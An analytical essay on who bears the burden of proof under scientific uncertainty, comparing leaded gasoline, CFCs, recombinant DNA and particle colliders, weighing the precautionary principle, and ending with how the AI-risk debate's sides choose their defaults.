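In three of the four disputes, people eventually abandoned the default they had started with. They stopped presuming that leaded gasoline and CFCs were safe and that recombinant DNA was dangerous. In those cases the default did not decide the outcome by itself, but it affected how long the answer took, what it cost and who did the research.

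| | Leaded gasoline | CFC sprays in the US | Recombinant DNA | Particle colliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default hypothesis | Safe | Safe | Dangerous | Safe in practice |
| Who set it | Ethyl and its owners; the 1926 committee followed them | Manufacturers, under laws that left products on sale until an agency acted | The researchers, then the NIH | The laboratories |
| Interim rule | Sales stopped for a year, then continued | Sales continued | Seven-month pause on some experiments, then work under containment | Work continued |
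| Standard of proof for overturning it | "An actual hazard" in 1925; "a significant risk of harm" in 1976 | Conclusive or probable harm, according to industry; "unreasonable risk", according to the CPSC | Never specified | Never specified |
| Who could produce the evidence | For about 40 years, almost only the industry | University, government and industry scientists | The researchers and specialists in gut bacteria | Physicists, nearly all with ties to the experiments |
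| How long it lasted | About 50 years, to 1973 | About two years after the first warning, to 1976 | About four years at full strength, to 1978 | Still in place |
| Outcome | Widespread harm | A ban from 1978, before any measured ozone loss; the hazard was real | No known epidemic | No disaster |

The default for colliders is the hardest to identify. Brookhaven and CERN set out to show that their machines were safe, as if the machines were presumed dangerous until proven safe. But neither laboratory said what finding would stop its project, and work continued throughout, so in practice they presumed safety.

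### Why did only the biologists presume danger?

In each case the people running the activity set the first default. Anyone who wanted a different one had to persuade them or find an authority that could overrule them. According to *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), from the policy institute IGSD, Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC sprays in December 1974 because it was better to be safe than sorry. They could not impose one themselves. The biologists controlled their own work, much as Ethyl controlled its fuel, but chose the opposite default.

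The money already invested fits all four cases and could explain this, but the dates fit less well. Ethyl's owners, the CFC manufacturers and the physics laboratories had spent heavily by the time of their disputes, while hardly anyone had put money into recombinant DNA in July 1974. However, Midgley was assuring the Surgeon General that streets would stay free of detectable lead in 1922, before the fuel went on sale. By 1973 the leaded gasoline industry had far more at stake than in 1925, but it still lost the presumption.

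Legal power explains when outsiders could overturn a default better than it explains how the default was set. In 1925 the Surgeon General could only give advice, while in 1973 the EPA could order refiners to cut lead. But no law made the biologists pause, and the EPA did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators for a decade after it gained the power to.

Whether a hazard had a specific causal mechanism did not predict the default. Molina and Rowland had described a chain of reactions that other chemists could check, and doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but CFCs and leaded gasoline were still presumed safe at first. The biologists' work started from a default of caution, even though they could describe only a sequence of possible accidents whose odds nobody knew.

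The availability of cheap substitutes best explains why hairspray and refrigerators were treated differently. It can't explain the biologists' case, because they had no substitute for the new technique. In the lead dispute, the two sides disagreed about whether a cheap substitute existed.

The biologists and their staff would also have been the first to fall ill, whereas Ethyl's executives did not work in the Bayway plant. This explanation fits the colliders poorly, because the physicists would have died with everyone else. It holds only if the people in charge take the hazard seriously, as Berg did once he found he could not be certain his staff were safe.

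Four cases are too few to choose between five explanations. Suppose that each explanation is worthless and predicts "safe" or "dangerous" by the toss of a coin. One explanation would then match all four defaults with a probability of 1/16. The chance that at least one of the five would match them all is

1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.28

The fact that the money explanation fits every case is therefore weak evidence for it. Money and personal risk may well have together influenced the biologists in 1974, when they would lose little money by pausing and had reason to fear for themselves.

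### Knowledge and control

In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, gives a more general reason why innovations usually get the benefit of the doubt. He notes that an innovation's benefits tend to be expected, arrive soon and go to particular buyers and sellers, while its harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and shared by everyone. Recombinant DNA in 1974 was nearly the reverse, since most of its benefits were years away and the people most likely to be harmed early on were laboratory workers.

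Parson starts from a dilemma that the historian David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people know too little about its harms to regulate it well. Once they know enough, too many people have an interest in keeping it as it is. Parson thinks the dilemma is real but milder in some cases than in others, depending on how much people know about a risk and how much control they have over it. He finds that societies have managed three kinds of risk fairly well:

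- Risks that work in familiar ways, even when the technology is new. Engineers may invent a new engine, but chemists already understand the pollutants in its exhaust.
- Rare disasters in systems with many layers of precaution, such as civil aviation and nuclear power.
- Extreme risks from scientific research itself, including recombinant DNA and colliders. Knowledge is very weak here, but control is strong because public agencies fund most of the work and the researchers form small, close networks.

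Three other kinds have been harder:

- Risks with a newly discovered cause, such as the destruction of ozone by CFCs. The product is already in wide use, so honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with the arguments of people who sell it.
- Risks that depend mainly on how people react to a technology, such as the effect of smartphones on driving.
- Risks from loosely defined technologies, among which Parson counts artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. One name covers many different activities, so a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

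This helps explain why the biologists could stop within weeks while the dispute over CFC sprays took years. It does not explain which default people choose, since recombinant DNA and colliders belong to the same group but had opposite defaults. Parson attributes the lack of a moratorium on colliders to their long construction, because there was nothing to pause while people debated the risk. That was true before each collider started, but RHIC had been running for three years when Kent published his second critique.

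Leaded gasoline could go in either group. Lead poisoning was familiar in 1925, which should have made the risk easier to manage. But Parson also counts a cause as new if a known poison turns out to do harm at doses people had thought harmless. Henderson and Kehoe disagreed about whether low doses did harm, so nobody could have used the scheme at the time to tell how hard the problem would be.

Parson is cautious about calling the research cases successes. Nothing terrible happened, but he says the safety assessments may have been more a ritual than a sound basis for going ahead, and that people may have been lucky.

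### Did the times change?

Ethyl kept its presumption of safety for half a century, while the makers of CFC sprays lost theirs about two years after the first warning. Some writers in the 1970s thought the burden of proof was moving towards innovators in general. Chemical Engineering and News described an older practice of accepting any product that survived in the market unless someone convincingly showed that it was harmful. It reported that even the makers of cars, pesticides and detergents now had to prove their products harmless.

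The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation*, from the mid-1970s, opposed the change. It argued that nobody could study a complex innovation completely in advance, and that an accurate forecast in 1890 of more than 50,000 road deaths a year would have stopped the car. It also suggested that people who already lived comfortably were more willing to give up new technology for safety. If so, growing wealth might explain part of the change, but the four cases provide no way to test this.

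The period alone explains little about the outcomes, because opposite results occurred in the same years. The NIH relaxed its DNA rules in 1978, most European governments put off strict limits on CFC sprays, and the United States did nothing about CFCs in refrigerators. The new agencies and laws had a more direct effect, even where they did not change the default. They partly account for what some people saw as a shift in the burden of proof, because the standard of proof was lower and a public agency was able to meet it.

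### Did changing the rules change the answer?

It is easier to see the effect of a default by following one technology through a change in its rules.

Leaded gasoline went off sale in May 1925 and came back thirteen months later without any change in Ethyl's default assumption. The default mattered most in January 1926, when the committee treated inconclusive evidence as no reason for a ban. The strongest rival explanation is that Ethyl could have resumed sales in most of the country whatever the committee assumed. Even New York City, which had the power to keep the fuel out, later gave up its ban.

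The European Environment Agency judged in an earlier report, quoted in its *Science for precautionary decision-making*, that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in such histories than a lack of trusted information. The two are hard to separate for leaded gasoline, because officials who were unwilling to restrict the fuel also failed to fund the studies that might have given them a reason to.

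The two court decisions on the EPA's lead limits are a better test. The default was the same in both, so it cannot explain why the full court upheld the limits that the panel had rejected. The most likely reason is the lower standard of proof. The strongest alternative explanation is that more judges voted, and some of them were more willing to defer to the agency. Catalytic converters would have removed much of the lead whichever way the court ruled.

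The contrast between American and European responses to CFC sprays is less clear. The Clinton White House later said that American politicians had been reluctant to ban valuable chemicals on the basis of an uncertain hypothesis, until further research overcame that reluctance. Most European governments had the same research but waited. European producers had a healthier market to defend, and this commercial difference is the strongest rival to the explanation that Americans presumed danger while Europeans presumed safety.

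A wider comparison also counts against a general difference in national attitudes. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) scored how strictly each side regulated 100 risks, drawn at random from a list of 2,878, in every year from 1970 to 2004. It found no significant difference on average, but some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), by several of the same researchers, attributes the differences over particular risks to specific crises, institutions and people. The researchers were defending their own book against a rival's, but their random sample is much better evidence about national habits than a single dispute over hairspray.

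A low standard of proof can do little by itself, as the later history of CFCs in the United States shows. Congress adopted one in 1977, but the EPA did not use it against refrigerants or foams for ten years. When governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut CFCs, Benedick recalled, nobody had measured an increase in ultraviolet radiation at the ground, and the existing measurements showed a decrease. Better chemical evidence and DuPont's change of position are enough to explain the treaty without a change in the default.

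The clearest example of people giving up a default of danger is the NIH's relaxation of its DNA rules from the end of 1978. Most participants credit new evidence about K-12, the weak laboratory strain of *E. coli*, while Susan Wright attributes the change to pressure from industry and other interests. On either account, the presumption of danger did not stop the research. The colliders allow no such comparison because their default never changed.

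### Delay, cost and who did the research

How long each default lasted seems to have depended on whether the people who wanted to overturn it could produce the evidence. For about forty years, lead's critics had neither the money nor the access to do so, and poor instruments also slowed the early work. University chemists could test the case against CFCs without the manufacturers' permission, and biologists could study the K-12 strain of E. coli themselves.

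Yandell Henderson's experience shows how the choice of default could affect who did the research. The Bureau of Mines invited him to join its study of tetraethyl lead, which General Motors was paying for. According to Needleman and Gee, he would investigate only on the assumption that the compound should stay out of general use until there was "absolute proof" that it posed no danger to the public. The bureau went ahead without him, and he soon lost his long-standing contract with the bureau and another with Standard Oil. Needleman and Gee regard this as harassment. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show why the contracts ended.

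In the CFC dispute, Europe accepted deep cuts about a decade after the American spray ban, and American producers lost a share of the world market by acting first. Both sides eventually gave up CFCs for nearly all uses.

LeRoy Walters estimated that the biologists' default delayed them by two or three years at most. It also favoured researchers who had access to high-containment laboratories. The presumption of danger lasted longer in farming. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Science versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, by Henry Miller and Gregory Conko, compares crops made with recombinant DNA with those made by older methods. Plant breeders had sold about 2,250 varieties created with radiation or chemicals, which change genes at random, without first putting them through formal review, but crops made with recombinant DNA needed lengthy approval even for small changes.

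Miller and Conko say that American rules made field trials of these crops 10 to 20 times as expensive as trials of nearly identical conventionally bred plants. They write that university researchers with small budgets ran fewer trials, and that large companies bought smaller companies that could not afford to comply. The cost figure needs some caution because it comes from an earlier book by Miller, and the institute campaigns against regulation. The industry might also have become concentrated for other reasons. But it is believable that the rules favored large companies, because anyone who has to prove safety needs money, just as Ethyl's critics needed money to prove harm.

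### Why do people remember these four disputes?

Historians write about a selective sample of disputes, which can make a default look better or worse than it was. Suppose people presume 1,000 new products safe and 20 turn out to be harmful. If historians write about 10 of the harmful products and 5 harmless ones that caused a scare, two-thirds of the products they cover were harmful, although the true share was 2%. Wrongly presuming a technology harmful is a harder mistake to find, because if people never develop the technology, nobody discovers that it was harmless.

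In the early 1970s, before anyone suspected CFCs, scientists worried that nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer. Mégie writes in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* that this threat turned out several years later to be scientifically unfounded. A comparison that used this case instead of CFCs in spray cans would make early warnings look much less reliable.

Wiener and colleagues argue that studying only prominent risks leads to false generalisations. Avoiding this takes a lot of work. Hammitt and colleagues collected 11,992 descriptions of risks from 252 sources and spent about a year reducing them to a list, which still includes only risks that someone had thought worth writing down.

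### How many alarms were false?

Critics of precaution often say it leads to many needless restrictions. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume of case studies, published in 2001, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of works.

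To count as a real false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67 to 95%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list of verdicts adds up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 |
| No regulator had acted | 11 |
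| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk might increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Ozone loss was on the list as a real risk. Leaded gasoline, recombinant DNA research and colliders were not on it.

Only two of the four accepted false alarms were restrictions on a technology: US warning labels on saccharin and the Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to approve food irradiation. In the third, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected. In the fourth, the government vaccinated 40 million Americans in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

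Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but their figures don't support conclusions that strong. They counted how often critics' accusations held up, whereas measuring how often precaution goes wrong would require a sample of precautionary rules. They also used a default of their own, counting a case as a false alarm only when strong evidence showed the activity to be harmless. That standard is close to the proof of safety that nobody could provide for recombinant DNA. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

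The sweetener cyclamate is one of those undecided cases. The Hudson Institute had presented the 1969 American ban, which cost the food and drink industries an estimated $120 million, as a clear mistake.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, the reviewers had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or uncertain statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could hide many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might get somewhat different numbers, but they stand by their main finding.

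A smaller study avoided some of these problems. In a 1977 book, Edward Lawless listed controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. A generation later, Allan Mazur checked 31 of the health warnings against what scientists had since learned. He found that 18 were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. His share of false warnings, 42%, is much higher than Hansen and Tickner's, partly because he included warnings that no regulator had acted on. Lawless compiled his list before many of the answers were known, so hindsight had less influence on which cases it included.

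Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was right. By this test, Molina and Rowland's paper deserved more initial trust than a reader's letter about black holes. But the test would have counted against Rachel Carson, who was not working as a research scientist when she warned about DDT in *Silent Spring*.

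## Who should carry the burden of proof while evidence is missing?

While evidence is missing, the burden of proof should usually fall on whoever can most easily get the evidence, and for a new product this is normally the company that makes it. How strong the evidence must be is a separate question, which depends on how much harm would come from allowing a dangerous product and how much from restricting a safe one.

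The simplest way to work it out needs three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a technology is harmful. Let *L* be the extra loss from allowing it if it is harmful, and *C* the benefit lost by restricting it if it is safe. Allowing the technology is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the average cost of allowing it is *p* × *L*. Restricting it is a mistake only if it is safe, so the average cost of restricting it is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Restriction is the better choice when

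*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that keeping a safe solvent off the market would cost $10 million (*C*) and selling a harmful one would cost $990 million (*L*). The threshold for restricting the solvent is then a 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%, chance of harm. If a toxicologist puts the chance at 3%, allowing the solvent costs $29.7 million on average and restricting it costs $9.7 million, so it should be restricted. At 0.5%, allowing it costs about $5 million and restricting it about $10 million, so it should go on sale.

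The threshold is a standard of proof, and we can use the formula to see what some familiar standards assume. The makers of CFCs wanted the government to show "probable" harm, a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Judge Wright's principle in the leaded gasoline case, that a more severe harm needs a proportionally lower probability, is almost the same as the formula when *L* is much larger than *C*, except that Wright left out *C*. Insisting on conclusive proof of harm sets the threshold at 100%, which ignores the harm from missed hazards, while insisting on conclusive proof of safety, as a doctor did over leaded gasoline in 1925, sets it at zero, which ignores the harm from false alarms.

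In his online essay *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik prefers expected-value calculations, which contain no default hypothesis, to any fixed burden of proof. He imagines two pesticides, one 90% likely to cause cancer and the other 40% likely, according to early studies. A regulator who presumed that both cause cancer until proven otherwise would spend as much effort on restricting the second as the first.

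In his other example, presuming that a new chemical is dangerous keeps a known danger in use. Bleaching paper with chlorine produces dioxin, a potent carcinogen. Suppose someone invented an equally cheap bleach with unknown by-products. If regulators assumed the worst about it, paper mills would have to keep using chlorine, even though the new by-products would very probably be less toxic than dioxin.

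### What the rule leaves out

The formula covers a single choice between allowing and restricting, but people can often wait for better evidence. Suppose a new coating would bring benefits of $10 million a year for ten years if it is safe, and do $30 million of damage a year if it is harmful. *C* is $100 million, *L* is $300 million and the threshold is 25%. Experts put the chance of harm at 10%, so under the formula the coating goes on sale. But suppose a one-year study would settle the question:

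| Policy | Average loss if the damage stops when sales stop | Average loss if one year of sales causes all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for ten years | $30 million | $30 million |
| Restrict for ten years | $90 million | $90 million |
| Pause for a year, then decide | $9 million | $9 million |
| Sell for a year, then decide | $3 million | $30 million |

If the damage stops when sales stop, the best policy is to keep selling during the study. If the damage cannot be undone, perhaps because the chemical stays in rivers for decades, a pause is best, even though a 10% risk is far too low to justify a ban. A pause gives up only one year of benefits, so its threshold is much lower, at 10 ÷ (10 + 300), or about 3%. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

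A pause is only as useful as the evidence that arrives during it. In the irreversible case, if sales would go ahead after an inconclusive study, the pause is worthwhile only if the study has at least a 30% chance of settling the question. Restrictions can also be hard to undo, for example if the only company with the necessary skills closes.

Tomasik makes a broader argument for waiting when a technology is unlike anything before it, such as machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. If the technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a short delay loses little, while a disaster might be permanent. But careful developers cannot wait too long if less careful ones might overtake them, and he would prefer agreements on control to a race. His argument is weaker when the benefits are urgent, as with a medicine for people who will die before a delayed version arrives.

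Regulators can also choose a restriction milder than a ban. Suppose a warning label on the coating would cost $1 million and, if the coating is harmful, prevent $100 million of damage, a third of the total. The label is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 1%, while a ten-year ban is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 25%.

The formula also treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of $20 with a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, but most people would rather lose the $20, just as they buy insurance. A government that shared this preference would restrict technologies at a lower probability of disaster than the formula gives.

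The most serious gap is that experts may disagree about *p*, the chance of harm. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and one expert puts *p* at 0.2% while another puts it at 5%. Their average is 2.6%, which favours a restriction. If nine experts say 0.2% and one says 5%, the average is 0.68%, which does not, so the decision depends on which experts the government asks. Tomasik concedes that such probabilities are somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks assuming the worst is even more arbitrary.

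### Can scientists leave the value judgments to others?

Because the threshold depends on *L* and *C*, nobody can tell from the data alone when the evidence is strong enough. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gave the best-known version of the argument. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should demand much more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work, not only when they choose what to study. He also wondered what probability the builders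 of the atomic bomb had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, though they had not calculated one.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas finds such judgments even in data collection. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent, which led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas argues that a pathologist who is unsure about a slide should consider whether it would be worse to miss a hazard by calling it healthy or to raise a false alarm by calling it cancerous.

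The usual reply is that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) made an early case for this. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. This is not very convincing, since a weather forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain without first deciding that the evidence for 70% is strong enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise governments.

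Douglas's better answer is that somebody must decide which slides show tumours before anyone can calculate a probability from them. Some errors are also very hard to estimate. Researchers often rely on death certificates for causes of death, but the certificates are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong.

Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* argues that scientists can avoid value judgments by wording their findings carefully and stating the uncertainties, as the UN's climate panel does. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the panel has to translate its findings, so it doesn't escape value judgments.

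Scientists can separate some of the larger judgments from their results. The pathologists could have published two tumour counts, one including every doubtful slide and one leaving them all out, so regulators could see whether the difference affected the decision. But scientists make too many small choices to report them all this way.

Estimating the chance of harm should be kept as separate as possible from deciding how much risk to accept, because otherwise the severity of the harm can be counted twice. Suppose a toxicologist believes the chance of harm is 0.5% but reports 2% to be on the safe side, and the regulator has already set a low threshold of 1% because the harm would be severe. The regulator keeps the product off the market, but would have approved it if the toxicologist had reported 0.5%. Scientists should therefore give their best estimate, state any cautious assumptions behind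 it, and let a public body decide how much weight to give to approving a harmful product and to blocking a safe one.

### Does the precautionary principle forbid everything?

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This permits early action but does not shift the burden of proof. In 1998 a group that included scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued the stronger Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity.

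Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle as sensible but obvious. He attacks a strong version that requires governments to regulate any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. For example, slow approval keeps dangerous medicines from patients but also delays useful ones, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

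Sunstein uses arsenic in American drinking water to show how complicated applying the precautionary principle can become. Cutting the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. But the head of the EPA warned that the expense could close local water companies, and that their customers might then dig wells with even more arsenic in the water. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they tend to mind a loss more than a missed benefit, and to trust nature more than new technology.

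Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that Sunstein criticizes an extreme version of the principle that few people defend. In Sachs's version, governments presume that they should regulate any activity that poses a serious threat, even when the science is incomplete. The activity's proponent can rebut that presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable. Legislators decide what counts as acceptable, and they may let the proponent meet that standard by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

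For decades, American law has required some people and companies to prove safety or competence before they act. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug after applying to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objected. Since then it has needed the agency's approval, so a drug can no longer become legal because officials did nothing. Every state also requires doctors to prove their competence before they practise. Licensing must lead to some deaths, because about 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals when Sachs was writing, but that has not paralysed any legislature.

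Lawmakers can also make exceptions where a restriction would create risks of its own. Critics of precaution often point out that banning the pesticide DDT could increase malaria deaths. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, banned DDT globally but let governments register to keep using it against mosquitoes.

These examples show that a rebuttable duty to prove safety is workable, but not that it gives the best results. Sachs points to the success of the American drug industry under the approval system, but nobody can count the medicines that companies never developed because approval cost too much. Legislators therefore still need to consider Sunstein's warning that caution also harms people.

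Sachs accepts that the burden of proof does not suit every risk. Earthquakes and epidemics have no proponent who could carry it. He would also leave chainsaws and skydiving to the courts and insurers, because people who use chainsaws or skydive know the danger and can sue if a company is careless.

Sunstein and Sachs disagree less than their articles' titles suggest. Sunstein suggests responding to weak evidence with more research, to stronger evidence with public warnings and to still stronger evidence with controls. Sachs also lists warnings and partial restrictions among his possible interim rules. But Sunstein wants regulators to compare all the costs and benefits, while Sachs thinks they often cannot do this without "heroic modeling assumptions". Sachs also objects that the comparison can favour a product that makes people ill if its profits and jobs are worth more than the damage.

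### Why a company may prefer not to know

Regulators cannot compare costs and benefits, or estimate *p*, until somebody produces evidence. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner explains why a company with no duty to prove safety may be better off not testing its products. Someone who falls ill and sues must usually show that the product was the cause, and is unlikely to have any research to use if the company has done none. Any research the company has done may become the main evidence against it. Testing also does little for sales, because customers tend to assume that products are safe.

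Suppose a product will earn $50 million, a safety test costs $3 million, and there is a 10% chance that the test will find a hazard and end sales:

- If the company may sell without testing, it expects to earn $50 million without the test and $42 million with it.
- If the company may sell only after a clean test, it expects to earn nothing without the test and $42 million with it.

The product and the test are the same in both cases, but only under the second rule does the company gain by testing.

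The available figures fit this explanation. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that 25% of drugs and their ingredients and 38% of pesticides and their ingredients had no toxicity information. For other chemicals in commerce, most of which needed no testing before sale, the share was 76 to 82%. Part of the difference may arise because companies have to study drugs anyway to see whether they work. The missing information on drugs and pesticides also shows that a legal duty to test achieves little unless someone enforces it.

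American law on industrial chemicals made the problem worse. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA generally needed some evidence of risk or widespread exposure before it could order a company to test a chemical, and each order took two to ten years to complete. Sachs writes that by 2011 the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals in 35 years under the act's main power to do so. By then the European Union had adopted a rule, known as "No Data, No Market", that required companies to submit basic toxicity data for any chemical they made or imported in quantities of ten tons or more. Congress amended the American law in 2016, and the EPA must now reach a finding on a new chemical's risks before the chemical goes on sale.

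Giving companies the burden of proof tempts them to design studies that will find no harm. Ethyl paid for decades of research on leaded gasoline and never concluded from it that sales should stop. Regulators can reduce this problem by making the company pay for the tests while someone independent chooses the methods and publishes the results.

### When nobody can prove safety

A company can do every reasonable test and still fail to prove that its product is safe. Wagner distinguishes between questions that more testing would answer and questions that science cannot answer in practice. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million rodents and keep another three million for comparison, for up to two years. Even then, the result might not hold for people.

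A burden of proof can therefore amount to a ban even if the law describes it as a test. Suppose a regulator will approve a chemical only if the chance of harm is below 1%, and experts start at 10%. The best available study detects 80% of harmful chemicals and wrongly condemns 5% of safe ones. After a clean result, the probability of harm is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

At 2.3%, the chemical stays off the market even though it has passed the best available test. A second clean result would lower the figure to about 0.5%, but only if the second study was independent and would not miss the same harms as the first. If no such study exists, the company cannot meet the burden of proof, however much it spends.

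A ban may still be the right decision if the possible harm is severe enough. But legislators should then defend it as a ban, and count the benefits people will lose, instead of inviting companies to apply for an approval they cannot get. If legislators want some products to pass, they can say in advance which tests are sufficient. The National Research Council identified 33 laboratory tests that together give a rough idea of a chemical's long-term dangers, and thought that as few as 11 could be enough for substances with little human exposure. These tests cannot prove safety, but a company can complete them, and a regulator can then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

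### The four cases, judged by what people knew then

The historical disputes did not come with reliable values for *p*, *L* and *C*, but rough comparisons are possible:

- In January 1926, the signs that garage workers were storing lead, and the risk of slow poisoning across the country, justified limiting leaded gasoline to a few places while publicly funded doctors followed its users for years, since the promised fuel savings could wait.
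- In late 1976, a ban on most CFC sprays was justified because cheap substitutes kept *C* low and the National Academy of Sciences thought serious ozone loss likely, although its own figures suggested that waiting two more years would have done little harm.
- In July 1974, a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was justified because it cost little and nobody could rule out an epidemic, but by the summer of 1977 the evidence on the weak laboratory strain of *E. coli* was good enough to relax the rules for that strain.
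- In 1999, the possible loss from Brookhaven's collider was so large that, as Kent argued, the published risk limits were not reassuring by themselves, so the case for starting it depended on the physical reasons for thinking the true risk was far smaller.

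## Which defaults do the two sides of the AI risk debate argue from?

People who disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Some think that those who predict catastrophe must prove their case. Others think that anyone who builds machines more capable than people must first show that the machines will be safe. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question, so each side's conclusions depend heavily on its default.

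In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about current facts. Across all topics, pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85 against 5.47). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length, as people do when they think the burden of proof is on them.

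### "What is the testable hypothesis?"

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He argued that new technologies from electric lighting to the internet had set off panics, but accepted that a panic can start from a real problem. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asked those who predict disaster what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near. Their main answer, he said, was "You can't prove it won't happen!" That October he published a manifesto that listed the "Precautionary Principle" among the ideas he blamed for demoralising society, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

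Andreessen's questions are good, and chemists could have answered them about the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The theory predicted chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which they could look for before any ozone loss was measurable. A theory of AI catastrophe that predicts nothing before the catastrophe would be much harder to trust.

But Andreessen asks these questions of only one side. "AI will not destroy the world" is also a prediction, and he names no observation that would make him give it up. Rowland made the same complaint about the CFC manufacturers in 1975. AI also doesn't need to be alive to be dangerous. A chess program has no desires, but it can still beat people. When Andreessen says that people control AI, he assumes the answer to the main question, whether they would keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

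His argument about benefits is harder to dismiss. He calls developing AI a "moral obligation" because it could help cure diseases and raise living standards. If he is right about the benefits, a false alarm would do great harm, so regulators should demand more evidence before restricting AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, start from the more moderate default that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, through hospitals, companies and courts that take time to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they did not use the word to mean that AI would be unimportant. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

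Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They would rather ask how to make trials faster than treat the delay as a permanent limit. They want many kinds of defence against the risks, above all resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

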